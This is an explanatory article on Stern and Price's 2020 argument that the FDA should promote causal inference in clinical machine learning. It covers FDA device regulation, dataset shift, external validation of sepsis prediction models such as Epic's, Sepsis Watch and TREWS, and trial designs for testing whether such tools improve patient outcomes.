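# Stern and Price on causal inference and the regulation of machine learning in health care

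## What Stern and Price argued

A clinical machine-learning tool is software that has learned from patient data to detect, predict or recommend something in patient care. Some tools check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and others alert staff to a possible collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and medical devices, also reviews some of this software. Stern and Price (2020), in *Regulatory Oversight, Causal Inference, and Safe and Effective Health Care Machine Learning*, argued that the FDA should use its position to promote causal inference, a set of methods for estimating what would happen if someone acted differently, rather than what tends to occur together. They expected this to benefit even tools that the FDA does not regulate.

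Ariel Dora Stern, then at Harvard Business School and now at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, is an economist who studies the regulation, strategy and economics of new health care technology, according to MIT's profile *Ariel Stern*. W. Nicholson Price II is a law professor at the University of Michigan who also has a doctorate in biology. He studies how law shapes biomedical innovation, including medical algorithms, according to IHPI, the university's health policy institute.

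Stern and Price's article is a five-page commentary that presents no original data. *Biostatistics* published it online in November 2019 and in print in April 2020, as one of five commentaries on machine learning and causal inference organized by the journal's editors, Sherri Rose and Dimitris Rizopoulos. Robinson, Renson and Naimi wrote on structural racism and biased algorithms. Subbaswamy and Saria wrote on dataset shift, a difference between the data a tool was developed on and the data it is used on. Díaz covered ways of estimating causal effects with the help of machine learning, and Shalit (2019), in *Can we learn individual-level treatment policies from clinical data?*, wrote on choosing treatments for individual patients. Stern and Price covered law and policy. They cite the other four commentaries and leave the statistics to those papers.

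A made-up case shows the difference between predicting an outcome and finding its cause. Suppose a program learns from one hospital's records that patients whom the chaplain has visited are more likely to die within the week. The prediction may be quite accurate, because nurses send for the chaplain when a patient is very ill, but stopping the visits would save nobody. If the hospital then sells the program to one where the chaplain greets every new arrival, the predictions get worse, because a visit no longer indicates who is ill.

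### The rules in 2019

US law defines medical devices broadly, to include instruments, machines, implants and any "similar or related article" intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software can therefore be a device, whether it runs inside a physical device or stands alone. Regulators call the standalone kind software as a medical device (SaMD). Before first selling such a product, a manufacturer normally applies to the FDA by one of three routes, depending on risk. The most common is 510(k) clearance, for devices that the manufacturer has shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices.

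Regulators had a grid for judging the risk of stand-alone software. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, published it in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The rows show how serious the patient's condition is, and the columns show how much weight the software's output carries in the decision. The categories run from I, with the lowest impact on patients, to IV, with the highest.

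| Patient's condition | Output informs management | Output drives management | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Output that "treats or diagnoses" leads to action immediately or soon. Output that "drives" management guides the next test or treatment, for instance by identifying early signs of disease. Output that "informs" leads to no action in the near term. A condition is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. Software that tells a bleeding stroke from a blocked artery therefore belongs in category IV, because the choice of emergency treatment depends on the answer. A program that analyzes heart rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular rhythm is in category II, and one that stores old blood pressure readings for later review is in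 category I.

IMDRF states that the grid is only a shared vocabulary, not a regulatory classification. A tool's category depends on the manufacturer's description of its intended use. It does not depend on how the software works or how far a user can see its inputs, which matters a good deal for Stern and Price's case. A tool built on the chaplain's visits and a tool built on the causes of the illness would fall in the same cell if their makers claimed the same use.

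In April 2019 the FDA published its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, which addressed software that changes after sale. Until then the agency had typically cleared or approved only "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new patients, so its output may come to differ from that of the version the FDA reviewed. Under the existing rules, many such changes would have needed a new application. The FDA suggested that a manufacturer could instead submit a plan for changes with the original product. The first part of the plan would describe what the manufacturer expected to change, such as the software's accuracy or the makes of scanner it accepts. The second part would describe the data, retraining, tests and method of release the manufacturer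 would use to make those changes. If the FDA accepted the plan, the manufacturer could make changes within its limits and simply document them, while monitoring the product in real use and reporting to the agency periodically.

Under these bounds, a program for tracking how scars heal could not become one that diagnoses melanoma without going beyond its original plan. The FDA issued the paper only for discussion and warned that the scheme might require new powers from Congress. Part of the scheme survived, and the agency finalized its recommendations on such plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

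Stern and Price welcomed the proposal. They recalled critics' fears that rigid premarket procedures would keep these products from improving, and the only critic they cited was Price, for *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017). But the proposal dealt mainly with how a product may change, while they were concerned with what it had learned initially. The FDA did list four examples of good machine-learning practice in the proposal: data relevant to the clinical problem, consistent and generalizable collection, separate sets of data for training and testing, and clear output. None of the four covers whether the relationships a tool has learned are causal.

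### Tools that the FDA did not actively regulate

Stern and Price wrote that two groups of tools fell outside this system. One is some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians alerts or recommendations, such as a suggested dose or a warning that two drugs interact. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a device, provided that the clinician can review the reasons behind a recommendation. The FDA typically has no power to regulate software that meets this condition.

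The other group consists of systems that a hospital develops and uses itself. The article's two examples are TREWS at Johns Hopkins and Sepsis Watch at Duke, which monitor patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Stern and Price class these as laboratory-developed tests, which the FDA claimed the authority to regulate but had long chosen not to. The label fits only loosely, because a laboratory-developed test is ordinarily a form of in vitro diagnostic, which IMDRF defines as a device intended to examine specimens taken from the body. The sepsis systems calculate a risk from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record, without examining any specimen themselves.

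Whatever the right label, there was a gap in FDA oversight. One of the agency's hypothetical examples in 2019 was a program that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient's vital signs start to become unstable. The FDA placed it in category III on the grid, among products that drive management in a critical condition. A hospital's own sepsis alert does much the same job for similar patients, but according to Stern and Price it could be used without any FDA review.

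### The argument

Stern and Price begin with generalizability, meaning whether a tool's output holds for patients outside the data it learned from. They call it questionable, particularly where developers asked the software only to discover predictive relationships, which they say is how many diagnostic tools are made. They give several reasons. Hospitals curate their data ad hoc and for local purposes, and it remains difficult to transfer what a model has learned from one task to a related one. Training data can also be biased, because the care behind the records was unequal or because the hospital's patients and resources differ from those elsewhere. Stern and Price support each reason by citing other work, and they refer readers to Subbaswamy and Saria for the statistics.

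Stern and Price give the remedy one sentence, writing that causal techniques can help with some of these problems "by mitigating false attribution" but cannot fully address them. False attribution presumably refers to cases like the chaplain's, where a model gives weight to something that merely accompanies the illness. The sentence has no citation or example, so at this point in the article the claim is only an assertion. Their concession that causal techniques have limits is easier to defend. If a hospital's records contain hardly any patients from some group, a causal method cannot supply the missing ones, nor can it correct an entry that a clinic recorded in an unusual way unless someone knows about that practice.

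Stern and Price then turn to a precedent from drug regulation, the qualification of biomarkers. A biomarker, such as blood glucose, is a measured characteristic that indicates a normal or diseased process in the body or a response to treatment. The FDA can "qualify" a biomarker for a stated "context of use". According to the FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification*, the applicant submits a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering the evidence, then the full evidence, and the agency must accept each stage before the next. The context of use can be very narrow. One example in the FDA's *Context of Use* is a safety biomarker for detecting acute drug-induced changes in the kidney tubules of male rats. Once a biomarker is qualified, any drug developer may rely on it within that context. According to Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program*, the purpose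 is to allow use across development programs without repeated review of the evidence.

This account of how one regulatory decision can shape many later products is sound, but it is less clear that it applies to software. Stern and Price note that formal qualification has traditionally been used for drugs, not devices. They do not discuss a further difficulty, which is that the FDA qualifies the biomarker and not the method of measuring it. Blood glucose is easy to distinguish from the method, since several kinds of meter can measure the same sugar. But when a company's algorithm turns a voice recording into a score, it is much harder to say what the biomarker is apart from the algorithm.

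Such a score is a digital biomarker, a health indicator measured by software or sensors, often outside the clinic. Some digital biomarkers are old measures in a new form, like the readings a continuous glucose meter transmits. Stern and Price are more interested in entirely new ones, such as voice analysis that can predict the progression of neurological disease and smartphone tracking of movement to predict depression. All biomarkers need validation, which is formal evidence that they reliably indicate a patient's condition or outcome. Stern and Price say causal inference "may be especially important" for validating the new digital ones.

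Stern and Price support this claim with an example from Shalit's commentary. An algorithm that predicts which patients will benefit from a therapy may be of no use in a setting that differs meaningfully from the original one, "unless causal inference tools were used in development". This wording implies more than their earlier statement that causal methods ease only some of the difficulties. The example also involves estimating a treatment's effect, whereas a phone that registers signs of depression may be useful without doing so. The example therefore supports the claim for one sort of algorithm, and readers have to extend the argument to the rest themselves.

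They add that validation will sometimes require more transparency than certain machine-learning techniques allow, because researchers need to know what drives a diagnosis or recommendation. This is plausible, but transparency doesn't by itself provide causal knowledge. A perfectly transparent version of the chaplain program would show that it relies on the visits. A nurse would spot the problem immediately, but only by using knowledge that the display doesn't contain.

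Finally, Stern and Price expect that if the FDA validates digital biomarkers and other algorithms with causal methods, it may set standards for a young industry, which makers of exempt decision support and hospitals with their own systems may also come to follow. This is the article's most distinctive claim and its least supported, and they hedge it with "likely" and "may". They cite no earlier case in which device standards spread to unregulated products, and they do not say who would adopt the methods or why.

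FDA standards could affect exempt software if companies that sell both regulated and exempt software used one development process for both, or if hospitals learned to ask every vendor for the evidence that the FDA asks of some. Price made a similar suggestion in 2017, when he proposed that developers disclose enough for providers, hospitals and insurers to evaluate algorithms alongside the agency. But Stern and Price themselves point out that health care providers earn their money by delivering care, not by doing research, so they have little reason to pay for validation even where they would benefit from it. A good FDA standard might therefore not change what a hospital does with a sepsis alert it built itself, unless someone pays for validation or requires it.

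Stern and Price make a mild request of the FDA, which is that it should be "promoting and facilitating" appropriate causal inference. They do not propose a requirement, name the products that would need causal inference, or say what evidence would be enough.

### Three causal questions

The article deals with three closely related questions, which a sepsis alert can illustrate. The first is whether a score developed at one hospital still identifies the right patients at another. The second is whether antibiotics now would help a particular patient. The third is whether fewer patients die because the hospital uses the alert. An alert can identify the right patients at a new hospital without showing a doctor whether antibiotics would help any one of them. It can also be accurate at every hospital and prevent no deaths, if the nurses had already noticed every patient it flags.

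Stern and Price devote their paragraph on generalizability to whether a prediction stays valid in a new setting. This question is why they bring in causal inference.

Stern and Price also address whether a treatment helps a given patient, though only through the example of the therapy. Shalit considers a simple version of this problem, the choice between blood pressure drugs A and B for one patient, judged by blood pressure over the following six weeks. *Utilising causal inference methods to estimate effects and strategise interventions* (2024) writes the effect of a treatment on patient *i* as Y*ᵢ*(1) − Y*ᵢ*(0), the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient at the same time, so researchers estimate average effects for populations or subgroups. When they use ordinary hospital records, they must also assume that no unknown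 factor influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, an assumption that *From algorithms to action* (2024) calls unconfoundedness. If doctors gave drug A to the frailer patients and the records do not show frailty, drug A will look worse than it is. A randomized trial avoids this problem by leaving the choice to chance, but most trials are too small to model many patient characteristics.

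These two questions call for partly different methods. The estimators in Díaz's commentary measure the effect of a treatment or an exposure. Subbaswamy and Saria want predictions that remain stable when the setting changes, and they use causal reasoning to work out which relationships will still hold. Stern and Price call both approaches causal inference. A regulator who took their advice would first have to decide which methods a given product needs.

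Stern and Price only imply the question of whether using a tool improves patient outcomes. Early on they mention the "potential to improve patient care", and later they write that unregulated products, too, must be safe and effective if they are to create value for patients and clinicians. "Effective" could include better outcomes, but the test they describe is the validation of a biomarker, which establishes that a measure is a reliable indicator. According to the FDA, a biomarker is not an assessment of how a person feels, functions or survives. Stern and Price never ask a developer to compare patients treated with the tool and patients treated without it.

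Others have since focused on that comparison. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) observe that good scores on the usual measures of accuracy may not lead to better clinical outcomes, and they want developers to start from the outcome they hope to change and work backward to the model. Their approach is also causal, but it examines the effects of the tool itself, whereas in Stern and Price's article developers apply causal inference to patients' data while building and validating the algorithm.

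## Checking whether predictions hold in another hospital

In their companion commentary, Subbaswamy and Saria illustrate dataset shift with a program that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays but did much worse on images from another health system. They want developers to anticipate such differences and build "shift-stable" models, rather than retrain models after they fail.

A prediction tool estimates P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome Y given the patient's data X. Y might be death within a month, and X the patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The tool learns this relationship at one hospital, and anyone who uses it elsewhere assumes the same relationship holds there.

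If the other hospital's patients are different, for instance older, P(X) changes (covariate shift), but the tool can still be right about each patient if P(Y|X) stays the same. If the disease is more or less common there (label shift), sick patients may still show the same signs, but P(Y|X) changes, because a given sign more often has a harmless explanation where the disease is rare. If clinicians act differently, by treating earlier or by ordering tests for other reasons, P(Y|X) can change even if the patients are identical (concept shift). Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, point out that several of these shifts usually happen together in health care.

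When a disease is rarer, a smaller share of a tool's alerts are right. A tool with 80% sensitivity flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate, and if it has 90% specificity, it raises no alert for 90% of those who won't. If 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients deteriorate, the tool flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900, so 47% of its alerts are right. If only 20 of 1,000 deteriorate at another hospital, it flags 16 of them and 98 of the other 980, so 14% of its alerts are right. The tool separates sick patients from well ones equally well in both hospitals, but nurses at the second would have to check about seven flagged patients to find one who was deteriorating.

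Differences in care are harder to spot. In a project from the 1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. One model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. To take some invented figures, suppose that these patients have a 15% risk of dying on an ordinary ward and a 5% risk in intensive care, while other patients have a 10% risk. The model would predict a 5% risk for the asthma patients, and a hospital that sent them home because of that prediction would take away the intensive care that had lowered their risk. More records from the same hospitals would not correct the error.

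### Drawing the causal graph

A hospital considering a tool can first list what is likely to differ between its own wards and the place where the tool was developed. It can then draw a causal graph, check whether the prediction depends on a link that varies between hospitals, test the tool on its own patients, and adapt or reject it.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, provide a checklist of changes in technology, population and behavior. It includes obvious changes, such as a new scanner, and some that are easy to miss. They cite Agniel and colleagues, who found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did. If a hospital orders those tests routinely for everyone, their timing would give such a model misleading information.

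In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B if everything else stayed the same. Butler and colleagues add a marker for the setting, with an arrow to each variable that behaves differently from one hospital to the next. A simple graph for the chest X-ray program has two paths:

- pneumonia → shadows in the lungs → image
- pneumonia → hospital department → style of the image → image

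The second path exists because the sickest patients go to particular departments, which have their own scanners and habits of positioning and contrast. A program trained on whole images can use both paths. The first should hold almost anywhere, but the second depends on how one hospital is organized.

If the program then does badly at another hospital, the score alone doesn't explain why. The images may differ in style, the pneumonia may be milder, or the radiologists there may apply the diagnosis differently. The graph shows these possibilities, so someone can check them one at a time. For example, comparing patients within a single department removes most of the differences in style. Finlayson and colleagues report that Badgeley and colleagues did something similar with a program that detects hip fractures. Its performance dropped significantly when they matched the images on scanner and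 other details of the hospital process, so it had been relying on those details.

The right remedy depends on why a model fails. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the monitors give different readings from the first hospital's for the same patient. Investigators give more weight to the training patients who most resemble the new ones, but this barely helps because the hospital needs to calibrate its monitors.

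In another of their examples, a specialized hospital admits only patients with severe heart failure or severe asthma. Admitted patients without asthma must therefore have worse heart failure, so a model trained on admitted patients learns that asthma protects against readmission for heart failure. Butler and colleagues propose weighting each patient by 1/P(admitted | asthma, heart failure), which requires data on people the hospital turned away. This weighting would not have helped the pneumonia model, because treatment, not selection, made asthma look protective there.

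### Results at new hospitals

External validation means testing a finished tool on patients from a place or period not used in its development. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1.

In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 of the models (15%) had been tested at a new hospital. At those hospitals, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies, and by 0.391 in the worst case.

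The average fall is modest, but it probably understates the problem. The AUROC does not depend on how common the disease is, so the share of correct alerts in the calculation above could fall from 47% to 14% without changing the AUROC. Rockenschaub and colleagues mention a 2019 sepsis competition in which the AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the models did worse than making no predictions on a measure that rewarded timely warnings. The tests also lacked variety. Two public American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, appeared in 83% of the validated studies, and MIMIC comes from a single hospital.

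Sepsis Watch, the Duke system that Stern and Price used as an example, has done better. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a nonprofit system in Ohio. The model was trained on data from Duke patients in 2014 and 2015. The researchers ran it on stored records hour by hour and counted an alert as correct if the patient met the criteria for sepsis within 12 hours. About 3.4% of visits involved sepsis. Their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives these results for each department, with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

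| Emergency department | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 23.9% | 3.9 hours |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 23.1% | 3.7 hours |
| Green (standalone) | 0.960 | 16.3% | 4.9 hours |
| Wadsworth (standalone) | 0.928 | 20.1% | 3.4 hours |

Green had the highest AUROC and the lowest share of correct alerts, which is what one would expect if sepsis was rarer there.

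This is good evidence that the model still ranked patients well at the new hospital, but there are reasons for caution. The AUROC in Ohio was higher than the original one at Duke, which the preprint gives as 0.882 in one place and 0.83 in another. According to Rockenschaub and colleagues, a clear rise at a new hospital suggests that the patients there differ systematically, and Summa's may have been easier to rank. Most of the researchers worked at Duke, where the tool was developed, so the test was not independent. The workload is also uncertain, because the preprint reports both 7 and 29 alerts a day for the Akron City department, with about the same share correct in both cases.

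Valan and colleagues recommend that each hospital run a silent trial before setting its threshold. The tool runs on current patients, and frontline clinicians help check whether it flags the right ones before anyone relies on it for care. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest running a tool silently in a new setting.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known model to fail external validation is the sepsis model that Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations.

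The drop in AUROC from Epic's figures to 0.63 reflects both a new hospital and a different way of evaluating the predictions, and the AUROC alone can't show how much each contributed. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one in federal quality measures and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

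The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine linked hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied it in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at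 Emory, on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its nurses far too many alerts.

These figures may be somewhat too favorable because the hospitals were already acting on the alerts, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying the second version at Tufts Medicine while it ran without showing alerts to clinicians. Without local tuning, they still found an AUROC of 0.86 when they counted each hospitalization once. This suggests that tuning does not account for all of the improvement, although the patients and the definition of sepsis differed from those in the four-system study.

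But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse has to respond to an alert without knowing how the hospitalization will end. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each hour's scores by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. They argue that the usual method makes a model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score just before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis tend to go home sooner, so they have less time to trigger a false alarm.

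By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic's figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues. More than 100 organizations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan result.

### How much causal methods help

Epic's first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Drawing a causal graph would have given reason to question this choice, because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Like the chaplain's visit, such an order is informative elsewhere only as long as staff there behave in the same way. It also gives the doctor little new information. Wong, Currey and colleagues list the use of this predictor among the likely reasons for the poor results.

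Sepsis Watch is a counterexample. It is a neural network trained for prediction, and its inputs also include the medications patients have received, but it still performed well in Ohio. So a model can perform well at a new hospital despite a suspicious input and without a causal design. The best test of Stern and Price's claim would be to compare a causally designed model with an ordinary one at the same hospitals, which none of these validations did.

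Butler and colleagues conclude that reusable models require causal design. They use worked examples to show how to reason about a shift, but they do not report how much this reasoning improved accuracy. They also acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that some changes, such as shifts in professional norms, may be impossible to draw.

Making a model more stable can also make it less accurate. In one example, a model predicts severe dementia within two years from a biomarker and from whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. At a clinic that prescribes the drug late, a prescription is a sign of advanced disease, so a model trained there would raise false alarms at a clinic that prescribes it early. Leaving the prescription out protects against this, but discards information that is useful wherever prescribing habits are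 similar to the first clinic's. Butler and colleagues would keep the prescription in the model if the loss of performance at new clinics is small, and they concede that this is hard to know in advance.

Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) sound more skeptical in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, but they are writing about estimating treatment effects from ordinary records. They stress that no one can verify unconfoundedness from such records, because a relevant factor may be missing, and they want researchers to treat the results as hypotheses. Butler and colleagues themselves deny that causality is a panacea for dataset shift, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

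The warning about missing factors applies to prediction as well. If nobody knows that a hospital's technicians position the sickest patients differently, that habit will not appear in the graph, and a model that depends on it may be mistaken for a stable one. Predictions are easier to check, though, because the outcome eventually becomes known. A hospital can compare last month's sepsis scores with which patients developed sepsis, but it can never observe how a treated patient would have fared untreated. A regulator could therefore judge a score that is claimed to be stable mainly by its results at hospitals that played no part in its development, and use the graph to decide which hospitals would test it hardest.

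## Testing whether using a tool improves patient outcomes

A developer could follow all of Stern and Price's advice and still produce a tool that helps no patient. A stricter standard than theirs would require comparing the outcomes of patients treated with and without the tool.

Such a comparison estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the outcome with the tool minus the outcome without it, averaged over all patients. If Y is 1 for death and 0 for survival, a negative result means the tool saves lives. The tool's accuracy alone doesn't determine the result, which also depends on what staff do with the output and what they would have done without it.

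The alert in the earlier example flags 80 of the 100 patients who deteriorate among 1,000. Suppose clinicians would have treated 60 of those 80 anyway, but none of the 20 whom the alert misses, and that treatment cuts the risk of death from 30% to 20%. Without the alert, 12 of the 60 treated patients and 12 of the 40 untreated patients die, for a total of 24 deaths. With the alert, clinicians treat all 80 flagged patients, of whom 16 die, and 6 of the 20 missed patients die, for a total of 22. The effect is −0.002, or two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

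The same alert would save eight patients if clinicians had not already been treating any of the 80, but none if they had been treating them all. The alert could also do harm, because it flags 90 patients who will not deteriorate, and some of them may get antibiotics they don't need.

Much of the accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model seems to have come from patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's reported success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

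Even a tool that finds more disease may not prevent deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of tools in live use. In one, a trial with 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan, an alert based on electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.1% to 1.5% of patients. Deaths within 30 days were about the same in both groups, although that may be too soon for treatment to show a benefit.

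### Ways to make the comparison

The cleanest design randomly assigns individual patients to the tool or to usual care. In the invented example, a trial would need roughly 88,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 24 to 22 deaths per 1,000 patients at the usual 5% significance level. It would need so many because only 20 patients in 1,000 get different care.

Researchers can reduce it by running the tool on everyone, showing the alerts for only half of the patients, and comparing flagged patients whose alerts were shown with those whose alerts were hidden. If all 90 patients with false alarms survive, 18 of 170 flagged patients die when the alert is hidden and 16 die when it is shown. Detecting that difference takes about 10,200 flagged patients per group, and hospitals would still have to screen about 60,000 patients per group to find them. The comparison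 would miss any effect on patients the tool doesn't flag, such as nurses checking them less often.

Another Taiwanese trial in Taj and colleagues' review shows that a randomized trial with deaths as its main outcome is feasible. It randomized 15,965 patients of 39 physicians. For patients in one group, physicians received a warning when an electrocardiogram suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Most of the benefit was among high-risk patients. This would be expected if the warnings worked, because physicians received none about lower-risk patients, although Taj and colleagues treat it as a reason for caution.

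When one doctor treats patients in both groups, alerts about some patients may make the doctor more watchful with all of them, and the trial will then understate the tool's effect. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) explains that standard estimates of treatment effects assume that treating one patient does not influence another's outcome. A cluster randomized trial reduces the problem by assigning whole hospitals, teams or shifts. But patients in one hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 1,000 patients per hospital and a ρ of only 0.001, the sample size rises from 88,000 patients per group to about 176,000.

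A health system can also introduce a tool at one hospital after another and use those still waiting as the comparison. If the order is randomized, this is called a stepped-wedge trial. Escobar and colleagues studied a staggered introduction without randomization, in which remote nurses reviewed hourly risk scores for patients at 19 American hospitals. Among 43,949 hospitalizations that reached the alert threshold, the adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the program was running. Taj and colleagues point out that hospitals that started early may have had better staffing or computer systems.

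Comparing one hospital before and after it adopts a tool is cheaper, but anything else that changed in the meantime may explain the result. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* includes an evaluation by Verma and colleagues in which mortality fell after a tool was introduced. When they compared the fall with the trend in a control group, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the tool had no effect.

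Researchers who have only records of ordinary care must assume unconfoundedness, as they do when estimating a treatment's effect. They also need positivity, which means that every kind of patient had some chance of being in either group. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that an unmeasured factor can reverse the sign of an estimate, making a harmful intervention look helpful.

### TREWS and other sepsis alerts

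TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system that Stern and Price mention, has the best-known outcome results. In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on five hospitals where it had monitored 590,736 patients. They analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Patients whose alerts were confirmed in that time also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

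But all 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study has no group that shows what would have happened without TREWS. It compares patients whose clinicians responded promptly with those whose clinicians responded slowly or not at all. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the case is clear or the ward is well staffed, and those patients might have done better anyway. If clinicians instead respond fastest to the sickest patients, the study understates the benefit. Taj and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as serious. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is too strong because nobody assigned patients to a prompt or slow response.

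Taj and colleagues found three other studies of sepsis alerts in use. They rated the randomized studies on a different scale from the others, so the last column gives only a rough ranking.

| Tool and setting | Comparison | Patients analyzed | Main result | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag plus message to a pharmacist, one US emergency department | Randomized patients | 598 | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours, not 3.0; 24.1 of 28 days alive and out of hospital, not 22.5 | Low |
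| Alert on a staff display, one Thai emergency department | Randomized shifts; the control group had a rule-based alert | 574 | Antibiotics within an hour for 68.4%, not 60.1% | Some concerns |
| COMPOSER, two US emergency departments | Before and after | 6,217 | In-hospital mortality 1.9 points lower | Moderate |
| TREWS, five US hospitals | Prompt confirmation or not | 6,877 | In-hospital mortality 3.3 points lower | Serious |

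Both reductions in mortality come from nonrandomized studies. The pharmacist trial is the most convincing of the four, and its result matters to patients, but it was small and limited to one center. A hospital that installed the flag without the message to the pharmacist could not count on the same benefit. With COMPOSER, patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse acknowledged the alert and intended to tell the physician immediately.

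Other reviews do little to clarify the evidence. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation* includes two more randomized studies of sepsis tools. Shimabukuro and colleagues reported lower mortality and shorter stays, while Scott and colleagues found no material effect. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which the risk of death was 19% lower with sepsis alerts. The meta-analysis appears to cover alert systems in general, not only those that learned from data. Pooling studies also makes an estimate more precise but does not remove any bias the studies share.

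### Updating a model after a trial

By the time a trial ends, the developer may have replaced the model. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) worked out when data from the old trial can show the effect of a new version. Suppose a trial assigned some hospitals to an alert that goes off above a certain risk score, and the others to no alert. If the developer later raises the threshold, the trial already includes patients above the new threshold who had an alert and patients below it who did not. If the developer lowers the threshold, some patients whose scores would have been too low to trigger an alert in the trial will now get one, and the trial has no data on how such patients fare with an alert.

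The method depends on assumptions about how staff behave. One is that the same alert does a patient at least as much good when it comes from a more accurate model, because staff have more reason to trust it. Another is that staff treat a patient without an alert as they would if the hospital had no tool, which would be false if nurses took the lack of an alert as reassurance. Researchers can test both assumptions if the trial includes two models of different accuracy. If patients for whom both models gave the same output did worse under the more accurate model, the first assumption is wrong. If patients whom neither model flagged fared differently under the two models, the second is wrong. Chen and Oberst therefore advise trying several models in the original trial.

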